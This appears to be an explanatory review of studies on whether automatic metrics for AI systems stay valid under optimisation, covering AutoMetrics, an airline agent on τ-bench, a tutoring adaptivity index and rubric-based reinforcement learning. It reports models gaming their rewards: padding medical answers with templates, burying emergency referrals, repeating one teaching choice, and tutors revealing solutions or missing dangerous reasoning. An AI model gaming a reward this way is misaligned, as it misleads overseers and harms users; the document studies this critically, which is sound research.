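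Ryan and colleagues tested criterion validity on ratings they had not used to fit the metrics. They used Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how closely two rankings agree. In this invented example, a user has rated five travel plans and a metric has scored them.

| Plan | User's rating | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 72 |
| B | 4 | 90 |
| C | 3 | 81 |
| D | 2 | 40 |
| E | 1 | 55 |

Five plans make ten pairs. The user's and the metric's rankings agree on the order of seven pairs and disagree on three (A and B, A and C, D and E). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A τ of 0.4 is slightly higher than any value in the next table, yet in this example the metric ranks the user's favourite plan third.

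The next table compares AutoMetrics with a plain LLM judge, which received only the instructions or question given to the human raters. The language models Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini generated the metrics and did the judging.

| Task | People's feedback | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Score up to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.321 |
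| Chatbot helpfulness | Five-point rating | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | Five-point rating | 0.276 | 0.365 | −0.034 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat every other method in the comparison, including the plain judge, on all five tasks, though some margins were tiny. The paper's headline improvement over an LLM judge, up to 33.4%, is for product descriptions, but the values in the table, 0.382 and 0.272, give 40%.

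These correlations leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. For chatbot helpfulness, if ratings and scores both follow bell curves, a τ of 0.34 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.51, which means the metric accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no metric could predict, since two people may rate the same answer differently, but some will come from things people care about that the metric misses. The flawed metric in the first section's worked example had a higher correlation with user experience, 0.61, and searching hard for high scores on it still made user experience worse.

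Yes-or-no feedback creates many ties, which lower the highest τ a metric can reach. With the usual correction for ties, and if half the outputs are approved, even a perfect metric reaches only about 0.71. Under the same assumptions, a τ of 0.382 means that the metric scores an approved product description above a rejected one about 77% of the time. For code completion, a τ of 0.145 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

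The result of −0.034 on travel plans shows how much depends on the judge. The plans and ratings were the same as for Qwen3-32B, but with GPT-4o-mini the method produced a score unrelated to what users thought. The test was also small, since fitting used 37 of the 72 rated plans and left at most 35 for testing. On 35 plans, a useless metric can easily get a τ anywhere between −0.23 and 0.23. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one language model perform worse when another runs them, so a developer who upgrades the judge should refit the metrics.

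A metric can also match the ratings well without measuring user experience if the raters aren't the users. Raters judged the product descriptions as sales copy, and one of the selected metrics rewards leaving out drawbacks. The language model's example of a bad description mentions that the product "may clog pores", which a shopper would want to know. Optimising for this score could produce descriptions that the raters prefer but that are less useful to buyers.

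### Sensitivity and stability

To test construct validity, Ryan and colleagues checked whether the score falls when an output gets worse and stays the same when only the wording changes. They had a language model write versions of existing outputs that were subtly or obviously worse in a particular quality. It also wrote versions of equal quality by rephrasing, reordering or substituting synonyms. For each output i of N, let origᵢ, worseᵢ and sameᵢ be the rescaled scores of the original, the worse version and the equal-quality version.

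Sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[worseᵢ < origᵢ]

Stability = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ |origᵢ − sameᵢ|

The bracket in the first formula equals 1 when the damaged version scores lower than the original and 0 otherwise, so sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs with lower scores than their originals. A fall from 0.80 to 0.79 counts as much as a fall to 0.10. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score between the original and its equal version. A metric that gave every output the same score would have perfect stability and zero sensitivity, so the two measures are only informative together.

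The AutoMetrics scores fell for 81.0% to 97.8% of the damaged outputs, depending on the dataset, where random scores would fall for 50%. Stability was also better than for random scores. To check the test itself, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 original and altered sentence simplifications, and these ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80. The colleague did not give a lower rating to roughly one in six damaged sentences, so a metric that lowers the score of nearly all of them isn't necessarily more accurate than one that misses a few. The stability test is also somewhat easy, because the instructions tell the model to return the output unchanged if any edit would harm it, and an unchanged text should keep its score.

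An optimiser searches for outputs with higher scores, whatever happens to their quality. For example, it might add five attractions and three links to a poor itinerary. Neither test checks whether the metric would reward this. The sensitivity test takes normal outputs, makes them worse in ways a language model recognises as worse, and checks whether the metric, usually a set of LLM judges, detects the damage. The stability test makes edits that aren't chosen to raise the score. A metric can therefore pass both tests and still reward the wrong outputs once a system is tuned to it, as happened with a tutoring metric that rose while educators' ratings fell.

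### Tuning an airline agent

Ryan and colleagues ran one optimisation experiment, on a set of simulated customer-service tasks called τ-bench (the τ is unrelated to Kendall's τ). A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and the agent talks to the customer and edits the airline's database. *τ-bench* (2024) defines a verifiable reward, which a program computes without human judgement. The reward is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct outcome and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise.

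The researchers split the 50 airline tasks into 25 for training and 25 for testing. They ran the agent eight times on each training task and labelled the 200 runs with the verifiable reward instead of people's ratings. From these labels, AutoMetrics built three metrics that measure whether the agent applies membership benefits correctly, passes the right cases to a human, and follows airline policy. Their combined score had a Kendall's τ of only 0.25 with the reward. An automatic optimiser called GEPA then used this score to improve the agent over 2,000 rollouts (complete runs of a task), enough for 80 runs of each training task.

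| Agent | Success on the 25 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 |
| Optimised with the verifiable reward | 0.680 ± 0.11 |
| Optimised with AutoMetrics | 0.720 ± 0.06 |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AutoMetrics "can match or exceed Verifiable Rewards as optimization signal". The gain over the original agent was statistically significant, so a weakly correlated score was still a useful target at this level of optimisation pressure. The comparison with the verifiable reward is less informative, because scores of 0.72 and 0.68 on 25 tasks differ by only one success (18 versus 17) and the ranges overlap widely. The range for the verifiable reward also includes the original agent's 0.60, so it isn't clear that this reward improved the agent at all.

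AutoMetrics may also have helped the optimiser through the text it provides, apart from its scores. LLM judges explain their verdicts, and Ryan and colleagues note that these explanations can help with optimisation, whereas a verifiable reward is only a 0 or 1. The rubrics also state some of the airline's rules, such as when a passenger can cancel a basic economy ticket. Some of the gain could have come from the optimiser seeing those rules.

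The experiment is a good test of validity under optimisation. The researchers fitted a metric to a trusted measure, optimised the agent for the metric, and then used the trusted measure again on new tasks. They suggest that people's ratings could replace the verifiable reward, but that would introduce a risk that this experiment excluded. An agent that wrongly tells a customer that the flight has been changed fails the database check, but the customer might still give it five out of five at the end of the chat because they haven't yet discovered the error.

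The database check also doesn't measure the customer's experience. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund can earn full marks even if the customer is unhappy, and the reward is the same whether the agent was clear and quick or made the customer repeat everything. The three metrics inherit this limitation, since all of them concern the airline's rules. The rubric for transfers gives its top score to an agent that transfers customers whenever it is unclear what they want. With more optimisation, an agent might learn to transfer customers when one more question would have solved their problem.

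Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built from a narrow source can reflect quirks of the data instead of the quality of the system, and the 200 labelled runs came from only 25 tasks. They advise developers to collect varied ratings from the people whose opinions the metric should represent. The regression originally chose five metrics, and the automatic filter removed two because their weights were negative. The filter will miss some metrics that match the ratings by accident, so the researchers also want experts to read the chosen metrics and remove these. A travel expert would probably remove the criterion about the KFC dinner, but would find it harder to tell from the wording alone that a sensible criterion has too much weight or that an agent will learn to satisfy it with little effort.

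The airline experiment had no human customers or raters, so there were no users to ask again after the tuning. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues, from tests on the same benchmark, that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. Using real people is feasible, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people played the customer in τ-bench and then answered a survey about how well the agent had done. Giving the same survey to customers of the original and optimised airline agents would show whether the extra successes also improved the experience.

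## A tutoring metric that rose while educators' ratings fell

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained an AI tutor to score higher on an index of how well its teaching suits the learner. The index came from theories of learning, not from user feedback, but the study is relevant here because educators rated the tutor's outputs before and after optimisation without knowing that anything had changed. Nobody did this for AutoLibra or AutoMetrics. On the cases the researchers set out to correct, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

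The raters were educators who read lesson plans written for imaginary learners. Their ratings are expert opinions of the teaching and may differ from what a learner would say after following the plan.

### How the index scores a lesson plan

The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index (PAI) starts from a case, a text of 80 to 120 words about a learner. A language model wrote each case to convey five conditions: how demanding the learning goal is, what the learner already knows, how far they have progressed towards mastery, whether they study alone or with others, and the subject.

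The tutor reads the case and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, each with four options: the complexity of the content, the kind of mental task, the amount of support, the way the learner engages with the material, and the approach to the subject. The tutor also writes a short description of each choice, but the index does not include these descriptions.

Before seeing any output, the researchers drew up eleven tables with a score from −1 to +1 for each option under each condition. A decision's score is the average of its scores from the two or three tables that apply to it. Here are the published scores for the mental task when the learner is at the "skill building" stage and the goal is to apply or analyse something.

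| Option | Fit with the learner's stage | Fit with the goal | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Representation building | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (b) Iterative practice | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| (c) Contextual bridging | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| (d) Connective synthesis | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The PAI of a plan is the plain average of its 25 decision scores.

### Why repeating one choice gives the best score

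Suppose the tutor helps this learner form a picture of the idea, sets two rounds of practice, applies the idea to a new context, and then connects it with other ideas. This sequence (a, b, b, c, d) averages (−0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.30 for the mental task, while five rounds of practice average 0.75.

The same thing happens with any numbers in the table. Let s(x) be the score of option x for this learner, and let x₁ to x₅ be the choices in the five activities. The tutor's score is

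[s(x₁) + s(x₂) + s(x₃) + s(x₄) + s(x₅)] / 5.

Changing one choice doesn't affect the other four terms, so the tutor can maximise each term separately. Every term uses the same s, so the best option for the first activity is also the best for the other four. Better tables might change which option scores highest, but repeating that option would still give the highest possible average. Similarly, if a music app scored each song separately against a listener's fixed tastes and averaged the results, it would get its best score by repeating the listener's favourite song.

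The paper's title refers to this flaw. The index treats the learner as unchanged between the first activity and the fifth, although the activities in between were supposed to teach them something. In the learning theories behind the tables, the learner changes, and a teacher should, for example, withdraw support as the learner becomes more capable.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz write that each decision in each case has one best option, but their tables contain many ties. If every combination of conditions counts equally, two or more options share the top score in 35% of decisions. Alternating between tied options would score as highly as repeating one of them, so repetition is always among the best-scoring plans but not always the only one.

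### Tuning the tutor and asking the educators again

The researchers first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write plans for 2,000 cases. The plans scored +0.29 on average. They picked the 30 lowest-scoring cases for correction and kept the 8 highest-scoring ones unchanged as controls. Gemini's weights aren't public, so they tuned Qwen3-32B instead.

They used the tables to work out top-scoring choices for 589 cases, including the 30, and fine-tuned Qwen to reproduce them. Even where options tied, the training examples repeated a single option. The optimisation pressure was strong because every example already had the metric's maximum score. But the researchers put the repetition into the training data themselves. The experiment therefore shows what a model does after memorising the metric's best answers, not how quickly it would find them through trial and error.

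Thirty-one educators rated plans in two rounds several weeks apart. All had a degree in education and were students on a graduate programme about AI and education. Each rated eight cases from 1 to 5, overall and on each of the five decisions. In the second round, the 30 corrected cases came with plans from the tuned Qwen model, while the 8 controls kept their original plans. The educators did not know about the index or that some plans had changed.

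| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PAI, 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' overall rating, 30 corrected cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' overall rating, 8 controls | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Ratings of the corrected cases fell on all six questions. Ratings of the controls did not change by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.38), so the educators had not simply become stricter.

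The plans before and after tuning came from different models, which could also have affected the ratings. As a further control, the researchers ran the untuned Qwen model on the same 30 cases. It scored 0.059 on the index, against 0.051 for Gemini, and its plans were as varied as Gemini's. None of them repeated the same choices throughout, but after tuning every plan did so, at all five decisions. Tuning had the same effect on 200 cases outside the training data, even though the index rose there from 0.30 to 0.42.

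### An average that hid a falling component

On those 200 new cases, the score for the mental task fell from 0.24 to 0.04, worse than choosing at random. The tuned model gave all 200 learners iterative practice, whatever their knowledge or goals, whereas the untuned model had used all four options. The overall average still rose by 0.12, because the other four decisions gained about 0.20 each. Anyone who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that the tutor was adapting better to its learners.

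Unlike the repetition within each plan, this failure lowers the index score. According to the tables, iterative practice for everyone would score about 0.08 across all combinations of conditions, while the best choice for each learner would average 0.63. The same calculation for all five decisions gives a maximum PAI of about 0.66, well above the 0.42 that the tuned model reached. The model did learn to repeat itself, as the best-scoring plans do, but it often repeated the wrong option, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it "collapsed to that exact optimum in every case".

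The problem arose partly because the right mental task depends on the learner's stage, which the case texts barely conveyed. When the researchers asked Gemini and Qwen to identify the stage from the text, their agreement with the intended answer was 0.16 and 0.05 respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that used only the words in the text reached 0.15. The choice of training cases may also have contributed. They came from the conditions where Gemini had scored worst, and its lowest average was for novices at the skill-building stage. Iterative practice is the right task at that stage, so Qwen may have learned to choose it out of habit.

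An analysis of the model's weights fits this explanation. About 89% of the change from tuning was in the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into words. The tuned model had mostly learned to produce certain answers, and how it processed the information about the learner had changed little.

A second tutoring index shows the same masking under much lighter optimisation. In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) scored models' answers to programming students on six components. They then had the models rewrite 62 weak answers once, using the scores and specific advice. The average score rose from 0.537 to 0.586, but the scores for introducing concepts in the right order and for matching the intended level of thinking fell, from 0.586 to 0.553 and from 0.752 to 0.697 respectively. A large rise in the score for support,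 such as worked examples, outweighed both declines.

A course instructor judged 46 of the 62 rewritten answers meaningfully better, so a fall in one component need not make the whole output worse. But this was one person's opinion, and the instructor was asked specifically whether the answer now had a better support structure, which was the aim of the advice.

### Attempts at repair

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried to raise the index without losing variety. They trained four more versions of Qwen, each on examples that corrected one decision and left the others unchanged. On the 589 training cases, the untuned model scored 0.185 and the fully tuned one 0.40. The new versions scored 0.20 for content, 0.24 for the mental task, 0.25 for support and 0.10 for engagement. The researchers concluded that the index can rise substantially only if the plans become repetitive.

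The comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. Each new version corrected only one of the five decisions, so we might expect a fifth of the full gain, and two of the four versions exceeded that. The engagement version had only 52 training examples, compared with 589 for full tuning, and no educator rated any of the new versions. The corrected decision may also have lost all its variety. In the training examples, the most common option filled about 60% of the places on average, up from 49% in the original plans. If the corrected decision repeated one option five times and the other four decisions stayed the same, the average would be close to that, at (1 + 4 × 0.49) / 5 = 0.59.

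The second attempt changed the metric. The researchers rescored the existing plans as if the learner moved up one stage every two activities and became informed about the topic by the third. Repetition was then the best plan at every decision in only 45 of the 432 combinations of conditions. The advantage of the tuned plans over the originals shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 when they assumed faster or slower progress, so the plans that educators preferred never scored clearly higher. Across cases, changes in the new index were also almost uncorrelated with changes in ratings (−0.09). The researchers tested only whether the new index would detect the damage in existing plans. Nobody trained a tutor on it, so it is unknown what plans that would produce.

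Another option is to judge the whole lesson at once. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) reward complete conversations between a tutor and a simulated student. *PEARL* (2026) also has a judge assess the full exchange in light of the student's changing understanding. Such a judge can mark down a tutor for repeating itself, so the algebra above does not apply, although Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz believe that all rubric-based teaching scores share the structure of their own and include Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' work among their examples.

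Whole-conversation rewards also have loopholes. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded only the student's success on the problem after the conversation, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. A penalty for poor teaching reduced this to 5.4%, but the student's improvement in solving problems also fell, from 36 to 21 percentage points. In early experiments for *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for medical students revealed diagnoses too soon when the reward depended on the group reaching the right one. When the reward favoured friendliness, the tutor sometimes failed to correct dangerous medical reasoning.

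### Did a valid metric stop being valid?

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". The general claim follows from the algebra, because even if the tables were perfect guides to single activities, the best-scoring plan would still be one activity repeated five times. But the experiment shows a valid metric failing under optimisation only if the index was valid to begin with, and the ratings provide no evidence that it was.

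Before tuning, the correlation between the index and the educators' ratings was −0.15, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.39). Educators gave the 8 plans that scored highest on the index an average rating of 4.39, and the 30 that scored lowest an average of 4.46. These plans came from opposite ends of a set of 2,000, so a strong relationship should have been easy to see.

However, the ratings in the first round were too uniform to test the index properly. The educators gave 90% of plans a 4 or a 5 and did not agree on which were better. Even a good index couldn't correlate strongly with ratings that are mostly noise. After tuning, only 52% of ratings were 4 or 5, and agreement between educators rose from zero to 0.27, which is still low. The first round therefore leaves the index's criterion validity unknown, and the researchers now recommend including deliberately poor outputs so that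 raters use more of the scale.

Their defence of the index rests on other evidence. They derived the tables from established theories, fixed them before scoring anything, and found that the scores distinguished between cases. They also argue that the index would do well on the construct-validity checklist of Bean and colleagues, which came out of the review of 445 benchmarks. It asks the makers of a benchmark to:

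1. define what they want to measure;
2. measure only that;
3. use a representative set of tasks;
4. acknowledge the limits of reused data;
5. check whether the tasks have leaked into models' training data;
6. compare models with statistical methods;
7. analyse the errors;
8. justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

The checklist has no pass mark. Bean and colleagues expect trade-offs and ask developers to explain any item they skip. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise argues that construct validity isn't a single yes-or-no property.

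The index does well on the first item, which includes measuring the parts of a complex quality separately. Those separate scores revealed the fall in the mental-task component. The index does less well on the third item, which is for developers to verify the quality of automatically generated tasks. The texts hardly conveyed the learner's stage, even though it affects three of the five decisions. The researchers discovered this only in a later analysis and now advise checking that readers can recover every condition from the text before scoring against it.

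They also consider the checklist's warning against "single-point aggregation" relevant, and they say it refers to the kind of averaging that makes repetition optimal. Bean and colleagues' warning is about subjective labels. When raters disagree, a benchmark should show the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one number. That advice applies more to the educators' ratings than to the average of 25 decisions.

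On the main point, though, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz are right about the checklist. The closest it comes to the problem is a warning that repeated efforts to improve on a benchmark can lead to overfitting, with a recommendation to keep some tasks aside. Here, the index also rose on the 200 cases kept aside, so that precaution would not have revealed the problem. The checklist has no item on what a perfect-scoring output looks like. The researchers propose that developers publish an example of such an output, which for the PAI would have exposed the repetition before any training or rating.

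### What lowered the ratings

The educators noticed the repetition. An automated search found complaints about it in 16% of their comments on the weakest aspect of the tuned plans, and in none of their comments on other plans. Tuned plans had an average rating of 2.6 in responses with this complaint and 3.1 in the rest, which is still far below the original 4.46. The question asked for only one weakness, so some educators may have marked a plan down for repetition but named something else. Even so, other changes probably lowered the ratings too.

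The descriptions had become generic. In the training examples, the researchers paired each choice with one of 100 stock phrases that could apply to any learner. The tuned model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions word for word from these phrases. The share of words in the descriptions that also appeared in the learner's case fell from 21% to 3%. An educator judging whether a plan suits a particular learner would reasonably object to text that never mentions that learner. The index does not score descriptions, so this damage came from how the researchers built the training examples, not from the metric.

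They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two causes, but argue that the complaints about repetition must concern the choices, because the five descriptions of a repeated choice were worded differently. This is only partly convincing, because the descriptions were paraphrases of one another, so the educators also read the same idea five times. The plans also displayed the name of the chosen option in every activity, which made the repetition more obvious than it might be to a learner doing the exercises. The researchers suggest a cleaner test, in which educators would rate the corrected choices alongside descriptions that the model had written itself.

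No educator rated the untuned Qwen model either. The researchers reply that it matched Gemini on the index and in variety, and that its descriptions referred to the learner about as often. The last two similarities are reassuring, but the first is weak evidence because the index had no visible relationship with educators' ratings. If educators generally prefer Gemini's plans, the change of model caused some of the 1.43-point fall. It probably didn't cause all of it, given how repetitive and impersonal the tuned plans were, but we can't determine its share from this study.

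### Educators and learners

Educators can recognise an unsuitable plan, but they don't experience it as learners do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors. In 86.4% of them, the evidence went at least as far as judging teaching quality, but only 11.4% measured whether people had learned anything. The two can diverge, as with one tutor in the review that made students more engaged, though they did not learn significantly more in the short term than students who read the material.

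Some studies do measure effects on students directly. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and its analysis compared 2,383 students' gains between tests. It collected expert tutors' opinions of AI lesson plans in a separate study. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) scored a tutor's individual comments on students' code against a rubric, then checked whether the students used the comments in their next revision and whether they did so correctly.

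Learning gains don't capture a learner's whole experience either. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that rewarding a tutor for how much a simulated student could do alone afterwards gave it no reason to encourage the student or build rapport. A real learner might learn a lot from such a tutor and still not want to return. In the plans that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested, five rounds of practice might bore one learner and reassure another, and they could have learned this only from people who had worked through the activities.

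## Rubric scores as a training reward

Zhu and colleagues left reinforcement learning on AutoLibra's metrics for future work. The closest evidence on what would happen comes from experiments that train models on rubric scores. Like a set of induced metrics, a rubric is a list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to produce one combined score. In several of these experiments, that score kept rising after stronger judges had begun to give the answers lower scores.

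A rubric usually belongs to a single prompt, whereas AutoLibra applies the same few metrics to every session. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that criteria which recur across prompts, such as "well-organized", are especially easy to exploit. A model can satisfy them by doing the same thing in every answer, such as opening with a bulleted summary. By that argument, AutoLibra's metrics would be easier to game than rubrics. But they come partly from complaints, so they may penalise more bad behaviour than the rubrics in these experiments, which mostly list things to include.

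### From a checklist to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual calculation. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it is not. The reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (wanted criteria) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (unwanted criteria)] / Σ |wₖ| (all criteria).

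Here is an invented rubric for a parent who writes that their baby has a fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a feverish baby needs urgent care | +5 | Yes | No |
| Six minor points, such as offering fluids | +1 each | None | All six |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | No | No |
| Reward | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Answer B leaves out the most important advice and still gets the higher reward, because it collects enough minor points.

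The rubric experiments in this section use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. Training uses each answer's advantage instead of its raw reward. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If A and B were the only two answers in the group, B would have an advantage of +1 and A of −1, the same as if B's reward had been 0.9 and A's 0.1. So a small difference in reward can affect the model as strongly as a large one.

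### The over-optimisation curve

Before rubrics, developers mostly trained on reward models, and the standard account of how optimisation goes wrong comes from that period. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed to score far more answers than people could rate, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, trained on human preferences, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

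They measured optimisation pressure as the distance between the tuned model and the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the tuned model's outputs and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become. With d as the square root of that divergence, the change in the reference score followed these formulas:

Picking the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

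Here α describes how fast the reference score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data. When α and β are positive, each curve rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The formulas imply that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting score at about 2.7 times that distance. Picking the best of 1,000 answers reaches a d of only about 2.4, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

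Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty did not improve the reference score at a given distance from that model.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar over-optimisation in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that combining several reward models reduces gaming but does not eliminate it. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered rubrics harder to game because the criteria are explicit, but wrote that nobody yet knew whether rubrics reduced over-optimisation.

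Yang and colleagues then found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the model answered questions from HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against those criteria to give the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model at 20 times the price, marked the same answers against the same criteria to give the reference score.

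Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions the reference score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

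A reference judge that was merely stricter would lower the whole curve without bending it downwards, so Yang and colleagues look at how the gap changes and ignore its size. They concede that this doesn't rule out a reference judge whose errors change along with the answers. The empty templates make that explanation less likely, because a reader can see that they are bad without any judge.

### Judge error

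A developer cannot tell from a falling reference score what to fix. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may omit something important, so that a bad answer scores well even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a separate comparison for each fault.

To isolate judge error, the researchers changed only the judge and kept the answers, rubrics and formula the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with five passes through each set. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one pair of runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the other. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers again.

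At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
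| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. A developer who checked this judge before training would have found 83% agreement on medical answers, which seems high enough to use. But by the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new credits it gave were rejected by all three panel members.

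The share of rejected credits reflects judge error as well as gaming. An unreliable judge can change a criterion from unmet to met even if the model hasn't changed, so some new credits will be wrong by accident. These make up more of the total as real improvement slows. But results on HealthBench, the full benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations from which HealthBench-Hard comes, support the researchers' reading. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same growth in rejected credits.

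The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 33% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim, and in 18% the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions from each cause were almost the same. Many induced metrics could be prone to the first kind of error, because a definition that covers a whole group of comments tends to contain several requirements.

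Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each test prompt, and compute how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the panel's score both levelled off midway, while the training reward kept rising. Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap's shrinkage and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures depend on the same rubric, so neither can detect what the rubric omits.

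### Faults in the rubric

In the second comparison, the panel's three models judged medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges and answers were the same, so the reversal came from the rubric.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by about one point. Landgrebe and Smith noted that LLM judges often favour long answers, so a bias towards length cannot explain why these judges preferred the shorter answers.

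Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids something. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6%, but the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they did not retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid.

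*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the rubric differently, with one judge and two sets of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers held out of training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

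Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

Two judge models that were not given a rubric also compared 300 pairs of medical answers from the trained and untrained models. In their consistent decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94% of the time. But both judges strongly preferred the trained model for writing, and they disagreed with each other on science.

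The researchers could predict the problem from the reward alone. They edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. AutoMetrics tested sensitivity with edits that made answers worse, whereas some of the edits here imitate what a model would do to score higher.

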